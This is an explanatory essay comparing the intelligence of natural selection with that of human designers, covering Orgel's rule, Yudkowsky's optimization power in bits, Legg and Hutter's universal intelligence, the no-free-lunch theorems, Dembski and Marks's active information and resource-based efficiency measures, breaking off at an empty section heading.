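# How to judge the intelligence of evolution against that of human designers

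## What is being compared when evolution is set beside a human designer?

Through natural selection, inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become common in a population. Over roughly 3.5 billion years, this process has produced eyes, wings and brains without a mind directing it. Human designers produce telescopes, aircraft and computers, often within months, and they usually start with a plan. Both processes produce complicated things that work, and people disagree about which is more intelligent.

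"Evolution is cleverer than you are" is known as Orgel's second rule, after Leslie Orgel (1927–2007), a British-born chemist who studied the origin of life at the Salk Institute in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, expressed an opposing view in a blog post titled "Evolutions are stupid (but work anyway)", published a week after Orgel's death.

Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, jokingly attributed the rule to Orgel, according to the Salk Institute's *Salk Chemical Evolution Scientist Leslie Orgel Dies* (2007). *Leslie E. Orgel* (Dunitz and Joyce, 2013) traces the rule to experiments such as one that Orgel ran with the biologist Sol Spiegelman. They repeatedly copied the RNA of a virus in a test tube in the presence of ethidium bromide, a compound that interferes with copying. The original RNA could not replicate in 60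 micromolar ethidium bromide, but the evolved RNA replicated readily in 100 micromolar. The evolved RNA had also come to replicate best only when the compound was present, which nobody had planned.

Three readings of Orgel's rule all treat "you" as someone trying to foresee or explain what evolution does. Dunitz and Joyce take the lesson to be that evolution's twists are hard to predict, let alone outwit. The Salk Institute describes the rule as a reply to arguments from ignorance, such as "I cannot see how this could have evolved, so it did not." The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a passage from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the economics blogger DBx quotes, applies it to biologists who mistake a good design for a bad one. A person who is very bad at predicting or explaining what evolution does can still build things much faster than evolution can.

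Yudkowsky compares evolution and human designers by how they build things. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he writes that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and post the code for others to use, whereas a single helpful gene may need hundreds of generations to spread through one species. He concedes that biology still beats technology in some ways, since nobody could build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. In a companion post, *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007), he argues that evolution's slowness doesn't count against the theory. The first designer in the universe had no designer of its own, so it is remarkable that it worked at all. Orgel's rule and Yudkowsky's title can therefore both be true, and seeing where they do conflict requires some detail about the mechanism.

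### How natural selection builds things

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* (Ayala, 2007) gives the example of pocket mice in Arizona, some of which live on pale, sandy-colored ground and others on dark rock left by old lava flows. The mice vary in color because of inherited mutations in a single gene. On dark rock, owls and other predators that hunt by sight catch more of the pale mice, so dark mice leave more young. After enough generations, the mice on the lava are dark, although nobody chose them for their color.

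Biologists measure the advantage as fitness, the expected number of offspring of organisms with a given trait, relative to others in the population. If carriers of a gene have on average 1.03 times as many children as non-carriers, the gene gives a fitness advantage of 3 percent. A trait that made mice stronger, happier or longer-lived without giving them more offspring would not increase their fitness.

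So far this explains only a change of color. To get from there to an eye requires cumulative selection, which means keeping each small improvement and varying it again, so that gains add up over generations. Its opposite is blind search: trying designs at random, with no use made of earlier trials. Antibiotics show how far apart the two are. Suppose, with Ayala, that one bacterium in a million carries a mutation that protects it against any given drug. The chance that a single bacterium carries protection against three drugs at once is then

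(1/1,000,000)³ = 1/10¹⁸,

or one in a quintillion. Even a very sick person harbors only billions or trillions of bacteria, which is why doctors give three drugs together. Now suppose that a doctor gave the same drugs one after another. Among a few million bacteria there is probably one that survives the first drug. Its descendants soon number millions too, and among those there is probably one that survives the second drug, and so on to the third. Three rounds of a few million trials have replaced a lottery at a quintillion to one. The saving depends entirely on each partial success being worth something by itself, and the drug cocktail works because it takes that away.

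Partial successes are often useful. *The Watch and the Ribosome*, a book chapter on the machinery of cells, describes bacteria that evolved to digest nylon. Their first enzyme may well have been poor, but it was better than none, so it spread, and later mutations improved it. Living mollusks show the same thing for eyes. Limpets have a patch of pigmented cells with nerve fibers attached. Slit-shell mollusks have the patch folded into a cup, which gives some sense of the direction of light. *Nautilus* has a nearly closed cup with a pinhole, the sea snail *Murex* has a simple lens, and octopuses have an eye as complex as a human one. The series shows that every stage is useful to some animal, though it doesn't record how eyes evolved, because these animals are not one another's ancestors.

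Parts that depend on each other look harder to explain, since removing any one of them stops the machine. *The Wonder of Evolution* describes how they arise. Gene A is slightly useful alone and spreads to the whole population. Gene B is useful only where A is present, but A is now everywhere, so B spreads too. Then a modified version of A, called A*, appears that works better but relies on B. Now neither gene works without the other, although no step required two changes at once.

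Evolution and human designers both work within a search space, the set of all possible designs. Search spaces are large even for small objects. RNA has four letters, so a strand ten letters long can have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences. At a hundred letters the number is about 10⁶⁰, and no process could try them all. The designs that matter are those a process can reach from its current one. *Stupidity of Evolution*, a short encyclopedia entry by Vladimir_Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, holds that evolution can reach only a very limited area of the space.

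The main reason is the local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, although a better design exists further away. Alexander, in *Studies On Slack*, imagines a planet of eyeless animals on which an eye needs three parts. Each part requires extra food and is useless without the other two, so an animal with only one part is at a disadvantage and its line dies out. The planet stays eyeless however useful eyes would be. The usual example on Earth is the human retina, in which the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, the blind spot. If this arrangement is worse than the reverse, evolution has had no way to correct it. No single mutation turns the whole retina around, as Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007) points out, and an animal with a half-turned retina is blind. An engineer can put up with a broken prototype for a month to get a better product,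 but every generation of a population has to survive on the design it has.

### Process, products and the history of life

"Evolution is intelligent" could describe a process, the things it makes, or everything that has happened since life began. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

The process being compared with a human designer is mutation and unequal reproduction within one breeding population. Yudkowsky writes "evolutions" in the plural because genes become more or less common among foxes and, separately, among rabbits, and the two processes work against each other. Except among bacteria, which exchange genes, one population cannot copy another's inventions. Ayala reports that the placenta evolved three separate times in *Poeciliopsis*, a group of small fish, taking less than 750,000 years in each case. The later lineages got no help from the earlier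 ones, whereas human engineers would normally copy a pump already invented in a neighboring workshop.

Evolution's products are organisms, including their brains. Dennett finds "the sheer brilliance, the depth of insight" in nature's creations, and one can agree with him and still think the process that made them was slow and wasteful. Natural selection also made human brains, which can plan, but it does not follow that natural selection can plan.

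The history of life includes every lineage over billions of years, the more than 99 percent of species that have died out, and humans. Including humans causes a problem, because evolution could then be credited with whatever they make. One reader who commented on *The Wonder of Evolution* argued that evolution had built the computer on the desk, since it built the people who built the computer. Another answered that by the same reasoning the Big Bang built evolution. The second reader seems right, because if evolution gets credit for everything humans make, it cannot lose a comparison with them, and the comparison is uninformative. In a similar exchange under *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, one commenter said that an engineer deserves no more credit for her brain than a snake does for its rattle, and the reply was that she may deserve credit for using it well. A comparison between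 evolution and human designers needs to make the same distinction between the making of the brain and the work the brain then does.

### One engineer, a firm, a civilization

The term "human designer" is just as broad. It may mean one engineer or a firm, which can keep a project going when no one in it knows where the project is heading. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, tells the story of the Post-it note at 3M. Spencer Silver made a weak glue by accident, and Art Fry found a use for it after much trial and error. The process took twelve years, during which neither man foresaw the product.

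"Human designer" may also mean a whole civilization with its libraries, workshops and trade, which holds more knowledge than any one member could. DBx gives the example of an ordinary supermarket. Different people make the detergent jug, write the barcode software, and arrange the insurance and electricity, and no one alive could describe all the knowledge needed to keep the shelves full.

At this largest scale, human design starts to resemble natural selection. Wasserman describes a study of the sound holes in 470 violins. Over several centuries, these changed from the round holes of medieval fiddles to the long f-shapes of classical Italian instruments, and the longer holes gave more acoustic power. The study suggests that small copying errors by craftsmen supplied the variation, and that a preference for more powerful instruments determined which variations lasted. The measurements fit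 that account, but they would also fit a long line of makers who each lengthened the hole a little on purpose. Wasserman concludes that trial and error is a likelier explanation than forethought, which goes somewhat beyond the measurements, although no tenth-century fiddle maker was planning the eventual f-shape.

The comparisons in the opening sayings look uneven. Yudkowsky's programmer works for only one afternoon, but with a programming language, a computer and known methods that other people took decades to produce. The "you" in Orgel's rule is one person guessing about an organism shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection. A fair comparison would set one population against one engineering team facing the same problem, or all of life against all of civilization. Either comparison would have to include what each side started with.

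### Paley's watch and the blind watchmaker

People judged organisms as pieces of engineering long before the theory of evolution. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. Its parts fit together for a purpose, so he concluded that it must have had a maker, since there could be no "design without a designer." He argued that the same holds for the eye, which follows the same optical principles as a telescope. Darwin, who had enjoyed the book as a student, later wrote that natural selection had defeated this argument, so one could no longer claim that an intelligent being must have made the hinge of a mussel shell, as a man makes the hinge of a door. Darwin still attributed the door hinge to human intelligence, and Wasserman wants to reconsider that attribution.

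Richard Dawkins gave the idea its best-known name in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker* quotes a passage in which he calls natural selection blind because it cannot look ahead or plan and "has no purpose in view." Blind search is blind in a further sense, because it makes no use of earlier trials. Natural selection does use them, since each generation starts from the survivors of the last. People who hear "blind" and think of a whirlwind assembling an aircraft from scrap are confusing the two meanings.

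Someone can call this process intelligent without believing in Paley's designer. Dunitz and Joyce, who call evolution the better "designer", put the word in quotation marks and mean mutation and selection. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* reports an argument that biologists should stop telling the public that design in nature is an illusion, and should explain instead that real design can arise without a conscious designer. Yudkowsky accepts the same biology but objects that the praise is inaccurate. The remaining dispute is about how good the process is at designing, and the answer depends on the standard used.

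### Four standards

Evolution and a human designer can reasonably be compared on four things: results, resources used, inherited knowledge, and understanding. One of Paley's examples can distinguish them. Light bends less when it enters an eye from water than from air, so a fish needs a rounder lens than a land animal, and fish have one. Paley asked what more an instrument maker could have done to show knowledge of this principle.

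Suppose an instrument maker designs an underwater lens that focuses exactly as well as the fish's. The two designers get equal results, but they differ in how much work they needed. The instrument maker needed a page of calculation, while the fish lineage needed a great many generations, most of them with slightly worse eyes. Both also built on what came before, since the instrument maker did not discover the law of refraction or invent glass, and the fish population inherited a working eye from its ancestors. The question of inherited knowledge is how much of each lens to credit to the designer and how much to those earlier sources. The two also differ in understanding. The instrument maker can explain why water calls for a rounder lens and can use the same reasoning to design a diving mask. The fish's genes help to build a round lens but contain no explanation of why it should be round.

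## Should intelligence be judged by results alone?

Judging intelligence by results alone means comparing what designers produce and ignoring how they work. If a fish's lens and an instrument maker's lens focus equally well, evolution and the instrument maker get equal credit. The main attraction of this standard is that it allows a process without a mind to be judged on the same terms as an engineer. But comparing different kinds of results requires a common unit, and there is no obvious one for a lens and a drug-resistant bacterium.

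### Results in bits

Yudkowsky suggested a unit in *Optimization* (2008) and filled in the details in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Optimization power is his name for how improbable it is that a random pick would do as well as the outcome reached, expressed in bits. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Choose a search space and a measure on it, meaning a rule for how much each design counts. In a finite space one can simply count each design once.
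2. Choose a preference ordering, which ranks the designs from worst to best.
3. Find the share of the space that ranks at least as high as the outcome.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share.

In a finite space this comes to

optimization power = −log₂(designs at least as good as the outcome / all designs).

Suppose a chemist takes the 1,048,576 RNA strands that are ten letters long and ranks them by how fast an enzyme copies them. A process that ends with the fastest strand has hit a target of one in 1,048,576, which is exactly 20 bits. A process that ends with the 1,024th fastest has hit a target of one in 1,024, or 10 bits. Each further bit halves the target, and a one-in-a-million outcome is 19.9 bits.

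A design can score highly without being the best. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Faster and safer cars are possible, but almost no other arrangement of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would be a vehicle. Similarly, the human retina's blind spot lowers the retina's score very little, because nearly all other arrangements of the same cells would be useless for seeing.

Bits measure how rare an outcome is, not how good it is. The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), an online discussion, describes a hypothetical solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reader replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit is enough to reach that score, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. The reader is right, but this means evolution could beat an engineer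 by a hundred bits with a device that works only slightly better than hers.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

A single result may also be luck. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the artificial intelligence researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Players who say yes get the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. Someone too dim to notice the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter therefore average performance over many tasks, and informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

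In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent works that out after some rounds and changes its guess. The overall score is

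Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, anything that picks an action given the history so far, and μ is an environment. The sum runs over the set E of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

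By this measure, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is less intelligent than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because the crude program can learn simple patterns almost anywhere and Deep Blue can only play chess.

Legg and Hutter put no limits on an agent's internal workings, so their measure of intelligence could apply to a breeding population if someone specified its actions and rewards. Each generation could count as a turn, with the population's current mix of variants as the action and the number of surviving young as the environment's response. Fitness cannot serve as the reward, because it is relative and its average never rises. The reward would have to be absolute, such as whether the population survives.

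Evolution would do well on breadth. It has produced dark mice on lava, bacteria that digest nylon and fish with round lenses, which makes it less narrow than Deep Blue. It would do badly wherever speed matters. In one of Legg and Hutter's test environments, the agent earns a reward of 2^(−k) in turn k if its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but after ten turns less than a thousandth of the total reward is left. A population that needed a hundred generations to start alternating would gain almost nothing. Evolution would do better in environments that give their rewards later. Nobody can calculate its exact score, because K is not computable. Legg and Joel Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that this makes a practical test hard to build, even for computer programs. A reasonable guess is that evolution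 would score above Deep Blue and well below an engineer, who may spot the alternating pattern within a few turns.

### The exhaustive-search objection

Tim Tyler, a commenter on *Optimization*, objected that if one ignores the number of trials, the time and the resources, the "best" method is usually exhaustive search. A program that tries every design and keeps the best one always gets the highest possible score for that space, without any insight. Yudkowsky accepts this, and in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* he calls a program that plays provably perfect checkers the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient. He doesn't equate this power with intelligence, which he would measure by dividing the power by the resources used.

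In *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that a score based on results already accounts for time. If somebody is going to smash a machine in a year and it spends that year on an exhaustive search, it will achieve nothing, so its optimization power is zero. Another replied that exhaustive search would then have different scores after ten minutes and after ten years, so the method itself would have no single score. The first participant proposed scoring a particular system instead, including its hardware and power supply. For evolution, that system would be the Earth over 3.5 billion years. Its score would be well defined, but comparing evolution with human designers would then mean comparing a whole planet with a workshop.

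Evolution did not get its bits by brute force. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks show that Q random trials gain only about log₂ Q bits, so 1,024 trials gain just one bit more than 512. If life on Earth had made 10⁴⁰ blind trials, a number picked only for being large, they would have gained about 133 bits. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström estimates that, among all DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would produce a large animal or plant, which amounts to more than 3,300 bits. Häggström admits that the estimate is rough, but even a very large error would leave blind search far short. Tyler's objection holds in spaces small enough to search completely, where it is a strong reason not to equate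 intelligence with results alone.

Bits can also be a misleading measure of difficulty when the search isn't exhaustive. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks, each requiring a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may be equal. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when opened as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet a few lines of code solve the first task, while producing the song takes much more work. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy only because a person sees the pattern at once. It is the harder task for a searcher who guesses at random and learns only whether each guess is right. Optimization power therefore measures how hard a problem is for blind search, which may be a poor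 guide to how hard it is for an engineer or for natural selection.

### The choice of space and measure

People can measure the same achievement against different sets of possibilities. If the set contains only pale mice and dark mice, the evolution of dark fur on lava counts as 1 bit. If it contains every DNA sequence as long as a mouse's genome, the dark mouse represents an enormous number of bits, because almost none of those sequences would produce an animal. Nearly all of those bits were in place before the first mouse reached the lava, so 1 bit is closer to what selection did there. The larger number is closer to what the whole lineage has done since life began.

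Enlarging the search space can also raise the score without adding any work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of finding a short program that reproduces the human genome. The search could cover all programs smaller than one gigabyte or all programs smaller than ten. A sensible searcher would never look at the extra programs because they are too long to be of interest, but including them raises the same solution's score by about 72 billion bits.

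People also judge intelligence informally. Yudkowsky notes that a solution people see immediately feels probable to them, so they give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find it. This probably explains some of the scorn for the human retina. Turning it round is an obvious fix to anyone with a diagram, so evolution's failure to do so looks stupid.

Legg and Hutter try to avoid choosing among environments by including every computable one. They still have to measure K, the length of the shortest program for each environment, on a particular "reference machine," in effect a programming language. Changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. Bill Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that the choice of machine can decide the outcome. For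 any environment, one can construct a machine that runs it when given the one-digit program "1," which gives that environment a weight of one half. If every other program that runs an environment begins with a long row of zeros, all the other environments together weigh almost nothing, so an agent's score is roughly half its performance in the favored environment.

Engineers would win if the reference machine were built around designing a telescope within a month, but evolution probably would if it were built around keeping a lineage alive on a volcanic island for ten million years. Legg and Hutter could rule out such contrived machines as unreasonable, but they would then need to define "reasonable." *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a related objection, rejecting Occam's razor as a reason for the weights, though it supports judging intelligence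 by performance in many environments.

### Does evolution have a preference ordering?

An engineer can usually rank designs, if only by her client's specification, but evolution as a whole has no such ranking because foxes and rabbits evolve against each other. If someone added up the bits for both species, evolution would get credit for every adaptation and counter-adaptation, even though both species might end up about where they started. The ranking therefore has to use fitness within one population.

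Even a single population may lack a consistent ranking of gene variants. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky considers three variants of a gene, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If everyone in a population carries B, A spreads and replaces it, then C replaces A, and B replaces C. Selection favors the better reproducer at every step, yet the population ends up where it began. Calculating bits of optimization requires knowing what share of the possible variants are "at least as good as" B, and the cycle leaves that share undefined. Yudkowsky concludes that we cannot describe such a population as optimizing while it goes through the cycle.

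One reader objected that cycling between options can be sensible. Suppose a jailer offers a prisoner a choice of food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner won't choose the same thing each time, because what he wants depends on what he has just had. Fitness can work similarly, since it depends on which variants are already common. One could restore consistency by ranking whole situations, such as "carrying A where most others carry B," but comparing evolution with an engineer requires a ranking of designs.

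The difficulty hardly arises for many traits. A lens that focuses well under water helps a fish whatever lenses its neighbors have, and an optician can rank fish lenses and glass ones by the same test. But an observer could still pick a flattering ranking after seeing the result. Someone who flips a coin 30 times could claim to have wanted exactly the sequence that came up, and so score the outcome at 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this with two conditions. Stating a process's assumed preference and its power must shorten the description of what happens by more than the statement adds. There must also be no simpler account without preferences. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough, without assuming that it prefers heads.

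Reproduction passes this test in the case of the pocket mice. A biologist who knew how selection works, and that owls hunt by sight, could have predicted the mice's color without seeing them. The prediction doesn't require the population to have a goal in mind, though some definitions of intelligence do.

### Smooth landscapes and the no-free-lunch theorems

Biologists often picture a search space as a landscape in which each location is a design and its height is the design's fitness. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a landscape that has a single hill with one of the same size that has a mountain range. Reaching the highest point counts as the same number of bits of optimization power in both. But any process that keeps moving upward will reach the top of the single hill, while in the mountain range it will probably stop at a lower peak, called a local optimum. Success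 on the single hill therefore seems to be partly due to the landscape's shape.

David Wolpert and William Macready made this thought precise in 1997 with their no-free-lunch theorems. The basic theorem, as Häggström explains it, considers a finite set of designs, a finite set of possible scores, and every way of assigning scores to designs. A search method tests designs one at a time, without repeats, and may use all the scores so far to choose the next design. Every method has the same chance, averaged over all the assignments, of finding a good design within a given number of tests, so hill climbing does no better on average than blind search.

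A small case shows why. If there are three designs and each either works or fails, there are 2³ = 8 possible landscapes. If the first design fails its test, four landscapes remain. The second design works in two of them, and so does the third, so the failure doesn't indicate which to try next. Häggström compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck lying face down on a table, where no method of turning over the cards is better than any other.

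In his book *No Free Lunch* (2002), Dembski used the no free lunch theorem to argue against Darwin. He is a prominent advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things bear unmistakable signs of an intelligent agent's work. As Häggström reconstructs the argument, it starts from the fact that blind search could never have found the DNA of a large animal. By the theorem, no other method can expect to do better. If Darwinian search succeeded anyway, the method and the landscape must have suited each other from the start. Dembski thought that this fit itself needed a source, and that "all our evidence points to intelligence."

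### Active information

Dembski and Marks later put a number on the fit. Let p be the probability that a random search hits the target, and q the probability that the actual search does. The active information is

I₊ = −log₂(p/q).

A combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, illustrates active information. A thief who has time for eight tries succeeds with probability p = 8 in 100,000, so the difficulty is −log₂ p = 13.6 bits. If the thief is told that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain. The probability rises to 8 in 3,125, and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits. The tip therefore supplies 5 bits of active information, one for each wheel. A false tip would make the active information negative.

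When a search is certain to succeed, q equals 1 and the active information is −log₂ p. If the target consists of all designs at least as good as the outcome, this equals Yudkowsky's optimization power. Yudkowsky credits the bits to the process that hit the target, while Dembski and Marks hold that the process must have received them from somewhere.

Their clearest illustration is the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. Typing at random from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space would take about 10⁴⁰ attempts on average. A searcher who learns after each attempt which characters are correct needs at most 26, because she can try A in every position, then B, and so on. Dembski and Marks attribute the whole reduction to the information about partial success. This is fair for a computer program, since a programmer supplied the phrase and the rule for comparing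 attempts with it. Bacteria that face one antibiotic after another achieve a similar reduction without a programmer.

Dembski opens his 2025 monograph by asserting that people always had to program in the information that evolutionary algorithms output. This claim needs qualifying, even for computer programs. A forum post, *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, responds with the case of a critic who insisted that one such program was only repeating its input, but who failed to find the solution the program had found. The programmer had supplied a test for good answers without knowing the best one. The test itself does count as information in the sense Dembski and Marks use.

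In *The Search for a Search* (2010), Dembski and Marks ask where the help for a successful search comes from. Choosing a good search method is itself a search, and a difficult one. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) contains a related theorem: at most a fraction 2^(−b) of all possible search strategies gain b or more bits of active information. For 20 bits, that is about one in a million. Dembski now speaks of a law of conservation of information, which he compares to the second law of thermodynamics in *Nature's Missing Law of Information* (2025). The podcast episode *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026) presents his three candidates for the ultimate source of information: front-loading, brute chance, and an intelligence that cannot be reduced to anything else.

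Dembski and Marks deny that evolution creates information from scratch, which is a narrower challenge to biology than it sounds. In a passage quoted on the blog page *No Evo Challenge from Dembski*, they write that they do not dispute common descent, gradual evolution, or even that natural selection may be evolution's main mechanism.

### Replies to Dembski and Marks

In reply to the 2002 argument, Häggström points out that averaging over all landscapes with equal weight is the same as drawing each design's fitness at random, independently of the others. In a typical landscape drawn this way, changing one letter in a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as writing a new genome by chance. Humans mutate often enough that none of us would be alive if that were true. In real landscapes, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which is why climbing works. Häggström sees no need for a designer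 to explain this similarity, since similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature. Nobody has proposed a physical mechanism that would make all landscapes equally likely, so Dembski's improbabilities depend on a measure he chose.

Joe Felsenstein and Tom English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, argue that evolution would have active information even without smooth landscapes. They imagine an organism with a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters, which has 3,000 neighbors that differ from it in one letter. In each generation it moves to the fittest neighbor, if that is an improvement. After one move, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a single random guess to have landed on the best sequence. English also simulated this climber on a landscape of pure noise, where it typically ended on a peak higher than 99.98 percent of all points. These figures are less impressive than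 they look, because testing 3,001 random sequences would also raise the chance of success about 3,001-fold. Beating 99.98 percent of points corresponds to about 12 bits, while finding the single best sequence corresponds to 2,000 bits.

Felsenstein and English are more persuasive about the smoothness of fitness landscapes. Physical interactions tend to be weak at long range, so a change at one site in the DNA does not usually scramble the effects of all the others. Two harmful mutations usually do more harm than one, and two helpful mutations usually do more good. In the most favorable case, a landscape without local peaks, a process that climbs toward higher fitness could reach the best sequence within 49 steps from any of about 10¹⁰⁷ starting points, an improvement of about 356 bits over a random pick. They suggest leaving the question of whether a designer arranged the laws of physics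 to cosmologists. They also doubt that evolution is a search for a target, since a species can flourish without finding its fittest possible genotype.

Evolution does owe much of its success to the landscape, but engineers depend on smooth landscapes too. Making a beam slightly thicker makes it slightly stronger, and if small changes had random effects, neither calculation nor prototypes would help. An expert thief who tries eight different combinations without a tip about the lock has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, the same as a child. Similarly, Hibbard proved that every agent gets the same intelligence score if all environments of a given size that never repeat a state have equal weight, because an environment's past behavior then provides no information about its future.

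Designers can differ only where there are patterns to exploit, and different designers can exploit different patterns. Natural selection responds to whether small changes to the current design improve fitness. An engineer who understands light could design an eye even for the imaginary eyeless planet, where no small change toward an eye improves fitness.

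## How should the cost of the search be counted?

Judged only by its results, exhaustive search gets a perfect score however long it takes, so anyone who wants to call it unintelligent has to count the resources it uses. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing a system's optimization power, the improbability of its result in bits, by the resources it used. His *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes two similar earlier definitions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote of making the best use of limited resources, including time, and the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote of the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in a search space that looks immense. Neither of them specifies a unit of measurement, such as the bits Yudkowsky uses.

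Yudkowsky judged evolution harshly by this standard. He granted that it works across many domains, since it built both the bee and the beaver, but only by running millions of real experiments in which organisms lived and died. He cited the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that an hour of one graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not. The student reasons about whole classes of designs at once instead of running quadrillions of trials in her head, as an instrument maker who knows the law of refraction can rule out every lens that is too flat to work under water. Yudkowsky concluded that evolution is "unbelievably stupid" by human standards, and described it as design with an intelligence of zero. His own formula gives it a value above zero, because a positive number of bits divided by a finite cost is always positive.

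### Dividing by resources

Dividing the bits gained by the number of trials gives odd results even for blind search, which gains only about log₂ n bits from n trials. After 1,024 trials a blind searcher has 10 bits, or about 0.01 bits per trial. After 1,048,576 trials it has 20 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per trial. Its measured intelligence has fallen by a factor of 512, though its method hasn't changed. Evolution has been running for billions of years, so a measure that penalizes long runs this way will give it a low score regardless of its merits.

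A reader of Yudkowsky's proposal objected that efficiency and power are different things. Suppose one AI runs on a supercomputer and thinks like a third-grader, while another runs on a phone, uses a thousandth of the resources and thinks like a second-grader. Most people would call the first one more intelligent. Someone who admires evolution for the butterfly is probably judging it the same way, and won't change their mind because many insects died along the way. The reader is right about how people talk, but most people also wouldn't call a program intelligent for trying every possible move in checkers. IQ tests avoid this conflict by giving everyone the same resources, with equal time and no calculators.

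The economist Robin Hanson thought that "dividing by the resources used" made little sense, because "resources" is not one quantity. Economists use a production function, which relates output to the amount of each input. A bakery's output depends on its flour, ovens and bakers, and one can ask how many more loaves it would make with one more baker and everything else unchanged. An extra baker adds many loaves if there are idle ovens, but none if the flour has run out. Dividing loaves by "flour plus ovens plus bakers" would hide how much the value of each input depends on the others.

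*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) analyzes a simple model in which a sequence of letters changes at random and correct letters tend to stay in place. The search never starts if no letters change, but if correct letters change again too often, it loses its gains as fast as it makes them, and beyond a critical rate it becomes effectively random. More mutation helps a population up to a point and then harms it, so no single figure for "bits per mutation" could describe both cases. Hanson admitted that production functions also require difficult decisions about how to group the inputs and which of them to count as the system's intelligence. Population size, for example, could be a resource that evolution uses or a part of the searcher itself.

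Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that his division was "very naive", but pointed out that Hanson's rates also divide output by input, in smaller steps. He also doubted that economics could supply the missing common unit. Economists add up unlike inputs by using market prices, but people set those prices, and a society with foolish investors will misprice things. Evolution's inputs, such as a million years or a generation of mice, have no market at all.

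He was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. On this basis he still put humans first. He wrote that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make products "overwhelmingly superior to biology." This seems likely, but nobody can check it. One of his readers noted that a mind may be unable to use more resources than it is accustomed to, so its performance with few resources may not indicate how it would do with many. For instance, engineers would need some way to read the results of 10⁴⁴ experiments. Natural selection doesn't need one, because its results are the organisms that survive. A partial ordering also cannot rank two systems when one uses fewer resources and the other achieves more. This is true of the butterfly, which evolution used vast resources to produce and engineers cannot produce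 at all.

Researchers who measure efficiency still disagree about whether to combine the costs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a test that places AI systems in unfamiliar environments, defines intelligence as efficiency and lists data, time, computation and risk as possible costs. It then reduces them all to the number of actions a system takes to solve an environment the first time it sees it. This allows a direct comparison between people and machines, and fewer actions also mean less exposure to danger. Applying the same rule to evolution would require deciding what an action is. In a population of a million, evolution is a million times less efficient if each birth counts as an action than if each generation does.

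*A Matter of Time* (2026) counts data, energy, development and elapsed time separately, then combines them into a score. It recommends publishing the separate figures next to the score, so that readers can tell whether a conclusion depends on the weights. The figures can rank two designers without weights only if one uses less of everything listed. The paper also gives credit for an improvement only while the learner remains viable. That condition suits evolution, because populations have to stay alive throughout the search, whereas engineers can usually keep working after a design fails.

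### Orders of magnitude saved

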